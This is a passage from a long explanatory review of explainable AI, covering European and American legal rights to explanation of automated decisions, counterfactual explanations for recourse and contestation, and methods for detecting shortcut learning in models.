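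The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful, which many after-the-fact methods can't guarantee. If a surrogate such as LORE's tree disagrees with the black box about an applicant, a lender that sends the applicant the tree's rule is giving a reason that leads to a different decision from the one it made. The CJEU did not discuss surrogates, but a lender that relies on one now takes a legal risk as well as a scientific one.

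### Who weighs a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a member state can't decide the outcome in advance. A controller that claims a trade secret, or says that an explanation would reveal other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. According to the GDPR's preamble, this weighing should not end in a refusal to provide any information at all.

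This is a sensible answer to the checking problem, at least for people whose cases reach a judge. A judge with an expert can compare the agency's account with its formula, which CK can't do. But somebody has to take the matter to court, and few people would persist as long as CK did over a phone contract. More than five years passed between the first court ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

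### Whether existing methods are good enough

Before the judgment, Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) examined what European law, and in part German law, requires of explanation methods. They covered the GDPR, product safety and liability, and fiduciary duties, such as a manager's duty to act in a company's interests. Each area of law required different properties, and the methods then available did not fully meet any area's requirements. The methods fell short mainly in correctness and in showing how confident a reader could be in an explanation.

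In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a small study that used a questionnaire and interviews, legal experts found explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and short of information. A loan applicant would probably find them even harder to understand.

One likely cause is that most research on explainable AI, according to Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), focuses on technical metrics rather than compliance with regulation. A method can do well on fidelity or stability without showing a person which of their data affected the decision. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still calls explainability a "fundamental – yet controversial" requirement of European data protection law.

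### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. Two newer laws also cover decisions in which a person takes part.

The EU's AI Act contains its own right to explanation, in Article 86. It applies to the high-risk uses of AI listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* reproduces the text. The revised Consumer Credit Directive also contains a right to explanation, in Article 18(8), which has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws of the member states. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages.

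| Right | Which decisions | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III (except critical infrastructure), with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
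| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Assessments of creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |

If a loan officer considers an automated score and then refuses a loan, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, because a person made the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive gives the applicant that right if automated processing played a part. It also lets them state their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. For ordinary borrowers, this is probably the most useful of the three rights.

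Article 86 is broader but vaguer. The deployer must explain the "role of the AI system" and the "main elements of the decision taken". A bank might meet this duty by saying that the system's score counted for about half of its decision, and the applicant's income and missed payments for the rest. The text does not clearly require the bank to explain how the system arrived at the score, which the bank may not know if it bought the system.

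Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It should matter most to people the other two laws don't help, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had looked at an AI system's ranking. EU or national law can make exceptions to the right.

### Whether the 2026 Omnibus postponed Article 86

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but not the right to explanation.

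Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the amendments did not change, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the rules for high-risk systems in all but one paragraph of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments don't change it, since they skip from Article 77 to Article 95. The other new dates, such as those for newly banned uses and for marking AI-generated content, don't concern Article 86 either.

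Whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027 is less certain. Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, has been postponed. A bank could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators who rewrote the timetable in such detail would have postponed the right if they had meant to.

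Another amendment is a bigger problem for the applicant than the argument about Article 6, because it can exempt a system from the whole Act. Under the new Article 111, the Act applies to most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the postponed rules begin. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that started using a credit model in 2025 and never redesigned it might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The courts will have to decide how far the exemption extends.

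White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the AI Omnibus was part of a larger package that the European Commission published in November 2025. Another part of the package proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The regulation adopted in July 2026 does not include that change. It amends the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, and expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected.

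### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for its automated decisions about drivers. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

The case began with 171 French drivers, who complained to France's data protection authority, CNIL, through a human rights association. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It examined incidents from 2018 to 2022. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers flagged for fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The systems also suspended drivers with low customer ratings. The authority says some of these drivers lost their accounts permanently.

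CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber's decisions counted as automated because no human took part in them. They had significant effects because a driver without an account can't earn money through Uber. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber was fined for violating the prohibition in Article 22, and for violating Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

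The fine shows that regulators will punish a company for leaving significant decisions to software and for failing to tell people about it. It is much weaker evidence that they would punish a company for a poor or false explanation like the one CK received, because neither ground for the fine concerns the quality of an explanation given to a driver who asked for one. A poor or false explanation is also harder to prove.

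Requests for information did play a part, however. The Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped the French drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work, and Sterling reports that this eventually led to the Dutch investigation. A request that does little for one driver can become evidence when many drivers make it. But about six years passed between the complaint to CNIL in 2020 and the fine. The fine also doesn't compensate the drivers, and PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek damages for them.

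Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. If it wins the argument about permanent deactivations, it will still have to defend the temporary ones. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) notes that the authority has not published its own total. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover in 2025.

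### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Article 22B keeps strict limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Companies may automate other significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, ministers can add detail by regulation.

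So a company in Britain could lawfully suspend a driver by software alone if the safeguards were in place and it had a valid legal basis for using the data. Article 22C requires "information about" decisions and does not use the word "explanation". British courts may consider the CJEU's judgment in CK's case but don't have to follow it.

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation, though some states are introducing rules. From January 2027, California will require businesses to tell people, on request, about the logic and outcome of decisions on jobs, housing, lending and similar matters when the businesses use technology in place of human judgement. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data lenders hold, because a federal law already covers it. Colorado's rules on automated decisions take effect the same month.

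Since the 1970s, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses a credit application to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so the applicant never has to prove that it was solely automated. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

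In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance stating that these duties apply in full to lenders that use complex algorithms, even if the lender can't understand the model. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The act and the regulation stayed in force, so lenders still owe applicants the reasons, but applicants can no longer cite the guidance if a lender says it can't explain its model's decision.

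American applicants get their reasons sooner than CK did, but those reasons can explain very little. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary also allows a lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how it affected the decision.

The commentary also gives lenders a choice of how to select the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as in this invented example:

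| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The applicant's main problem is length of employment if the lender compares them with people who just passed (a gap of 20 points), but existing debts if it compares them with all applicants (a gap of 25 points). The lender may lawfully send either reason, and it doesn't have to tell the applicant which comparison it made. Users of SHAP face much the same choice when they decide which average to compare a person with.

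## Using an explanation to change or challenge a decision

An American applicant who learns that existing debts were the main reason for a refusal can pay off some of the debts and apply again, or object that the debts aren't theirs. Researchers call the first response recourse, which means getting a better decision by changing something within one's control. The second is contestation, which means challenging a decision as wrong or unlawful and having it reviewed.

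Recourse and contestation start from opposite assumptions about whether the decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that a person who seeks recourse accepts the lender's judgement and tries to become someone who would repay, while a person who contests the decision maintains that they would have repaid the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) adds that recourse presumes a cooperative lender, while contestation is adversarial. When a decision is contested, a lender that might be liable for a mistake has a reason to hide it.

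### Finding the smallest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) hoped that counterfactual explanations could help people understand, challenge and change decisions. They wanted companies to give them for all automated decisions, favourable or not, whether or not the law required it. A lender can give a counterfactual without revealing how its model works.

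To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered record x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's actual record.
- f(x′) is the model's score for the altered record.
- y′ is the score the person needed.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two records.
- λ is a number that sets how much missing the target score counts compared with changing the record.

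The computer repeatedly minimises the sum, raising λ each time, until the altered record's score is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different answers, which can all be true at once.

The result depends heavily on how the user measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k

where k runs over the features. MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a person's value for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot in that feature. This distance also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features.

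Several distance measures were tested on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, the LSAT. With a plain squared distance, one answer raised a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, although American averages normally go no higher than about 4. The recommended distance gave sensible answers, such as an LSAT score of 34.9 for the same student.

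For two Black students, the closest counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their LSAT scores. This was evidence that race affected the predictions. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

### A lender with one wrong record

An invented lender shows how much a true counterfactual can leave out. The lender calculates

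score = 0.04 × income in thousands of euros + 0.3 × years in job − 0.5 × recorded defaults

and approves anyone who scores at least 1.7. A default is a debt that the person failed to repay as agreed. An applicant earns 30,000 euros, has been in her job for two years and has one recorded default, so she scores 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.3. The default actually belongs to somebody else with the same name.

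Any one of three changes would have won approval. To compare them, suppose that half of all applicants have incomes within 12,000 euros of the median, and that half have been in their jobs for a time within 1.5 years of the median. The median absolute deviations (MADs) are then 12 thousand euros and 1.5 years.

| Change | New score | Distance in plain units | Distance divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
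| Income rises from 30,000 to 40,000 euros | 1.7 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Time in job rises from 2 years to 3 years 4 months | 1.7 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Recorded defaults fall from 1 to 0 | 1.8 | 1 | No value (division by zero) |

Deleting the default is the smallest change in plain units, but raising the income is the smallest under the recommended distance. That distance divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is zero for defaults because most applicants have none. A programmer would have to replace the zero, and a small replacement would make the deletion look like an enormous change. Read literally, the squared term also penalizes the corrected record, because that record overshoots the target of 1.7.

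The lender writes to the applicant that an income of 40,000 euros would have been enough. This explanation is true and faithful to the model, and it gives her recourse. But it also hides her grounds for challenging the decision, so she may spend a year trying to earn more when she already qualifies.

Wachter and colleagues did intend counterfactuals to help people find errors, through what they call a "guided audit of the data". The person sees which facts mattered and checks whether they are right. This works only if the counterfactual includes the wrong fact. They also suggested giving people several counterfactuals, and a letter with all three rows of the table would have alerted this applicant to the error.

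### Advice that a person can follow

Later researchers mostly tried to make counterfactuals better for recourse. In 2019, Ustun, Spangher and Liu restricted the search to features a person can act on, which rules out advice such as becoming three years younger. This restriction makes sense for recourse but can make contestation harder. For example, it would remove the third row of the lender's table, because nobody can undo a past default.

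Huang and Grote argue that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both challenges and recourse. The features that matter most for a challenge, such as race, gender and age, are mostly ones that people can't easily change, whereas recourse depends on features they can change. This is a serious problem for the 2017 proposal.

Another difficulty is that changing one feature can change others. If the applicant gets her extra 10,000 euros by moving to a new employer, her time in the job falls to zero and her score to 1.1, lower than before. She would then need 55,000 euros. If she stays, one more year and a raise of 2,500 euros are enough. Karimi and colleagues argued in 2021 that advice should therefore recommend actions and account for their effects on other features, which a causal model can predict. They also argued that the method should look for the action that is easiest for the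 person.

Wachter and colleagues had left causes out on purpose, because they thought that accurate causal models were very hard to build and to explain to ordinary people, and that checking records for errors didn't require them. They are right about checking records, since one wrong entry needn't affect another. But the lender's example shows that advice that ignores causes can leave a person worse off.

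Even with a good causal model, no one can guarantee the result of a second attempt. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses the example of a student who fails an exam and retakes it. The hidden factors that influenced the first result, which might include luck on the day, may be only partly the same the second time, so an honest adviser would give the student only a probability of passing.

The model may change too. Suppose the applicant gets her raise to 40,000 euros within a month, but the lender has retrained its model on newer loans and each thousand euros of income now adds 0.035 instead of 0.04. She scores 1.5, and the lender refuses her again. Advice based on the smallest sufficient change has no margin for this. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed in 2021 to look for changes that would still work if the model shifted somewhat. Here, the safer target is an income of about 45,700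 euros, so the applicant would have to earn another 5,700 euros a year. People who follow the advice also alter the data that the lender uses for its next model, a complication that König and colleagues (2025) studied. A simpler solution would be for the lender to promise to honour its advice for a fixed time.

### Whether people do better with a counterfactual

In 2020, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticized counterfactual advice for often assuming that features are independent and models are fixed, which the later methods try to correct. They also argued that data alone can't show how hard a change is for a particular person. A lender that recommends a higher income may not know that the applicant looks after children and can't take on more shifts. She might find it much easier to use less of her credit limit, but the lender doesn't mention that option.

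One response is to ask people which changes they can make. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports an earlier finding that people benefited more from ruling out certain changes, or setting limits on them, than from ranking features by priority. This helps with the childcare problem if the lender asks and the applicant is willing to answer.

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested the objection in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025). Participants played career counsellors for students who had been turned down for an internship. Each refusal letter contained an explanation, and participants chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, with the goal of getting the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. Participants could see when each course ran, but the algorithm that produced the explanation did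 not have this information. In some cases, the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete.

The researchers compared other explanations with reason codes, which are short lists of the factors that counted most, like those American lenders send.

| Experiment | Alternative to reason codes | Success in reapplying | Time to acceptance when the timetable conflicted with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
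| 1 | One counterfactual | About the same | Longer with the counterfactual |
| 2 | Factors with their weights | No significant improvement | No significant improvement |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | Higher with the counterfactuals | Longer with the counterfactuals |

Participants given counterfactuals mostly focused on getting the student accepted, while those given lists of factors more often considered speed as well. A precise instruction seems to have discouraged people from looking for a better plan. This supports Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, although the third experiment suggests a second counterfactual is worth adding.

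The experiments compared explanations only with each other, so they don't show how much any explanation helps compared with none. The participants were also advising fictional students, and people who have just been refused something themselves may behave differently.

Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, even though reason codes did as well as the alternatives or better on most measures. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* notes that people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important features, but the internship experiments give good reason to doubt that such ratings show people get better results.

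### What people need for a challenge

There is less direct evidence on whether explanations help people find errors or win appeals. Many people expect them to. One American participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another thought an explanation might show a person that there was no reason to appeal. That would also be useful, as long as the explanation was true and complete.

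*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a crowdsourced experiment in which explanations and routes of appeal both made people rate a decision process as fairer. But the lender's applicant might also consider a clear letter about her income fair, even though the wrongly listed default would stay on her record. Yurrita Semperena also conducted interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that people's ability to contest a decision depended a good deal on others, such as officials and outside helpers.

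Job seekers seem to value human involvement more than a right of appeal. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which participants judged hiring processes with varying features. At an error rate of 10%, the average effect of human involvement was 0.286, compared with 0.150 for a right of appeal, 0.122 for an opt-out and 0.066 for a bias audit. The researchers measured the effect of explanation separately. The results show what job seekers prefer, not whether these features correct mistakes.

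An explanation is only one of the things a person needs to challenge a decision. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed public submissions on the subject, they must first know that a decision was made and that they can contest it. They need an explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, then a way to reach the reviewer, and finally the outcome of the review. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a study by Myers West of 230 users who had appealed against the removal of their posts from online platforms. Some said the platform had told them they could appeal but not how, a problem that a better explanation of the removal would not have solved.

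Where explanations do matter, a person needs one that supports their case, and may need other evidence too. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose lawsuit concerned personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual explanation could have shown that he would have got an interview with a better test result. This would have supported his case, but he would also have had to show that his illness caused the result and didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to help with this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have had none.

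The number of relevant counterfactuals can also grow quickly. A hiring model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing race and gender separately would miss this. With five yes-or-no features, there are 31 combinations of changes to test. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones, a practice Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

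Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose giving people the explanation that best helps them understand why the decision went against them. Huang and Grote reply, convincingly, that this isn't enough to challenge the decision. If changing only an applicant's race would have reversed a rejection, the applicant has grounds to demand a review, even if race wasn't the main reason for the rejection.

### Górski's case for justification

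*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the technical explanations lenders can now produce are often a "regulatory fiction", because they satisfy the law on paper without helping applicants. Developers designed explanation methods to help them improve models, but applicants need information they can act on, and raw weights, formulas or a statement that the lender used AI don't provide it.

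Górski argues that lenders should justify their decisions instead. A justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argues from them to the decision. It is modelled on a court judgment. A judge must give reasons and can't just say that an expert witness settled the matter, but doesn't have to describe what happened in their brain. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

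Justification would help the applicant in the example of the invented lender. She might accept a letter telling her that her income was too low, but a proper account of the facts would have to include the default, and she could then say that it wasn't hers. The lender would also have to show that its reasons were good ones, which a counterfactual does not require.

The evidence for a "regulatory fiction" is narrower than the claim. Górski relies partly on studies in which lawyers struggled with explanations that highlighted passages of text, and in which tax lawyers found technical explanations unlike anything in their usual work. These findings concern raw technical output, so they are much weaker evidence about a plain sentence such as "an income of 40,000 euros would have been enough", which is easy to understand even though it may be the wrong thing to tell someone.

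A more serious weakness of justification is that it can persuade without describing how the decision was made. Górski compares these justifications with the reasons judges give, which he accepts may differ from what influenced the judge, such as intuition or personal bias. Similarly, a lender whose model marked someone down for their address could write a persuasive letter about their income. Every sentence in the letter might be true, but it would not state the procedure "actually applied", as the EU's highest court requires. Górski also suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, though he warns that such models can invent facts. This would make persuasive letters easier to produce but no more faithful. An applicant needs a justification to argue with, and somebody with access to the model needs a faithful explanation to check that the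 justification is honest.

### What an explanation can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three popular kinds of explanation (counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors) generally can't show that a decision was wrong, even when the explanation is clear and faithful.

One way to judge a loan decision is by the lender's own standard. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with record x repays, and let τ be the lowest probability the lender accepts. The right decision is to approve the loan if p(x) is at least τ and refuse it otherwise. The lender doesn't know p, so it uses a model's estimate, and its copy of the record may contain errors. A decision is wrong if it differs from the one the lender would make with the true probability and a correct record.

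In one example from the German credit records, a decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. The two requests are almost identical, so the lender should treat them alike, and one of the two answers must be wrong. But the counterfactual doesn't show whether the mistake is the refusal or the approval.

A simplified version of their counterexample shows how the second case can arise. Suppose each person's record is a single number, their true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve everyone above 0.5. Its faulty model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.2, who learns that 0.26 would have been enough. The applicant is right to find this odd, but the refusal is correct, and the error is that the model would approve someone at 0.26.

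LIME has the same limitation. Around 0.6, the faulty model's estimate falls as the true chance of repaying rises. LIME would accurately show that a higher number counts against the applicant, when it should count in their favour. But the lender approves everyone near 0.6, and those approvals are correct. Anchors can also reveal a rule that conflicts with a good reason for the opposite decision, but the error may affect only somebody else.

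The proof is sound, but it shows only that these explanations are not sufficient by themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can still be a reason to look more closely, though they add that most models make errors somewhere. The tree in their German example was also unusually bad. It was right 68% of the time on data where approving everybody would be right about 70% of the time, so a carefully built model should produce fewer absurd results.

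The theorems do not cover SHAP. Separately, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a model is trained on strongly correlated features, as income and time in a job might be, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. SHAP's top feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. The reason ranked most important is therefore an unreliable basis for challenging a decision.

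Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, and this explains most of their apparent disagreement with Huang and Grote. If a counterfactual shows that changing only an applicant's race would have reversed a decision, the applicant may have a legal case without proving anything about repayment. Huang and Grote also ask only for enough evidence to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision. They propose three kinds of evidence:

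- **Wrong data.** If the lender trusts its model, and the applicant proves that her true record would have passed, the lender must accept that the refusal was wrong. The applicant with somebody else's default can use this argument.
- **Equally good models that disagree.** Developers make many arbitrary choices, and models that perform equally well overall can give one person different answers. If 40 out of 100 such models approve an applicant and 60 refuse, at least 40 of them are wrong about that person, whichever answer is right.
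- **Facts that the model left out.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can show the teacher earlier drafts. A loan applicant can do something similar with evidence the model never used.

Disagreement between models shows that the applicant's result depended largely on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to review the case. It doesn't show which group of models is right, so the refusal could still be correct.

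To find wrong data, people need to see their records and try out changes. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting them run a limited number of "what if" queries on the model, and Huang and Grote independently propose nearly the same thing. The applicant to the invented lender would see a default she didn't recognise, ask for her score without it, and get 1.8. She would still have to prove the debt wasn't hers, but she would know it was worth the trouble.

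Lenders will object that such questions could expose trade secrets or help applicants game the system, and that training extra models and reading more evidence costs money. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this burden, but argue that it may be questionable for a company to automate decisions if it can't give people enough information to contest them.

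## Industrial procedures and product standards

Applicants would have fewer wrong decisions to contest if engineers found a model's faults before anyone used it. Pedreschi and colleagues expected explanation to help with this. They wrote that explaining a model during development gives the developer "a further validation step" after the usual accuracy tests, as well as something extra to give the people who adopt the model. They expected companies to make safer products and manage their legal liability better as a result.

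One concern is that a model may give right answers for wrong reasons, such as recognising an object by its background. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

An accuracy test usually misses a shortcut, because the test data come from the same collection as the training data. Suppose 98% of the smiling faces in a collection have a dark watermark in the corner, and 98% of the other faces have a faint one. A model that uses only the watermark gets 98% of that collection right, but only 50% of a collection where watermarks have no link to smiles. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that a model trained on faces like these scored 51.3% on a collection without that link.

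Explaining the model makes such a product safer only if the engineer then notices the shortcut, repairs the model and documents the result.

### Finding a shortcut

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the inventors of LIME, give the best-known example in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They had chosen the photographs deliberately, to see whether people would notice the fault, although Pedreschi and colleagues describe it as an accident of the data.

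Twenty-seven students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same pictures again with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts that influenced each prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After |
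|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a big change, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to an engineer's work. A classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism was 94.0% accurate on its own test data but 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on features such as the names of frequent posters. A version cleaned of such features scored lower on the test data (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Paid online workers with no training in machine learning mostly picked the better one after comparing explanations.

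Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published models that seemed to detect the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models in the same way. Their 408 X-rays of COVID patients came from scientific papers and websites, while their 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore use any difference between the two sources to identify who had COVID. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

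That drop showed that something was wrong, and saliency maps suggested what. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these letters between X-rays of people with and without COVID, which changed the models' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The swap is much better evidence than the maps alone, because Adebayo's earlier sanity checks showed that maps can highlight things a network hasn't learned to use.

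DeGrave and colleagues also give the best argument for explaining a model even if it passes a test at a new hospital. Their networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at both the original and new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID at both, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still do well in the test. They conclude that developers should have to use explainable AI before a model reaches patients.

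### Shortcuts nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues already knew that their models failed elsewhere, and the students had seen two revealing mistakes. An engineer checking a new product may have no such clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using models that read X-rays of hands and knees or recognised dog breeds.

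They planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check that a model had learned one, they added the tag (or stripes, or blur) to images that the model had put in other classes, and counted how often it switched to the class that went with the tag:

reliance = (number of images that switch to that class) ÷ (number of images altered)

A model counted as faulty above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1.

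Saliency maps highlighted a visible tag when the researchers knew about it and chose images that contained it. On images without the tag, the maps gave no conclusive sign that the model was faulty. The maps also often highlighted the tag for sound models that ignored it. The methods had trouble with the blur even when the researchers knew it was there.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for the faulty models:

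| What people saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| The training images that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| The importance of concepts chosen in advance, such as stripes | 3 | 2 |

Only people who knew about the possible shortcuts and could test for them by name rejected the faulty model. Explanations made the others less keen on it, a slightly better result than the paper's title suggests. But people who saw the influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so part of the effect may have been general caution. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and concluded that some methods may be effective after all.

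One difficulty is that an engineer who looks at explanations one at a time may not see a pattern. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, automated the search for patterns in classifiers that recognise sounds:

1. The program silences parts of a recording to find out which parts affect the classifier's output, and keeps the most important tenth.
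2. Six AI models that can describe sounds write captions for what is left.
3. A language model reads the captions for 30 recordings of the same class and names five concepts that recur.
4. The program keeps a concept if at least three of the six captioning models support it.

The researchers trained five classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another one, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five learned to rely on the accompanying sound. The program identified that sound for three of them, reporting "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the fourth, trained on birds recorded in wind, it reported only "continuous sound", which an engineer might not follow up. It didn't name any of the accompanying sounds for classifiers that hadn't learned them, but it did report an "explosion" in ordinary applause. With only five pairs of sounds tested, the result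 is only promising. Still, the program worked without being told what to look for, and the 2022 methods failed under that condition.

Language models make other kinds of mistakes, whose causes are often harder to guess. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an AI investigator that finds causes by editing prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

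The researchers then tested three interpretability tools that turn a model's internal activity into text or labelled features. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, regardless of which of three companies' models served as the agent. The tools usually detected both the cue and the behaviour. But for one tool, which describes internal activity in plain language, the descriptions included a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

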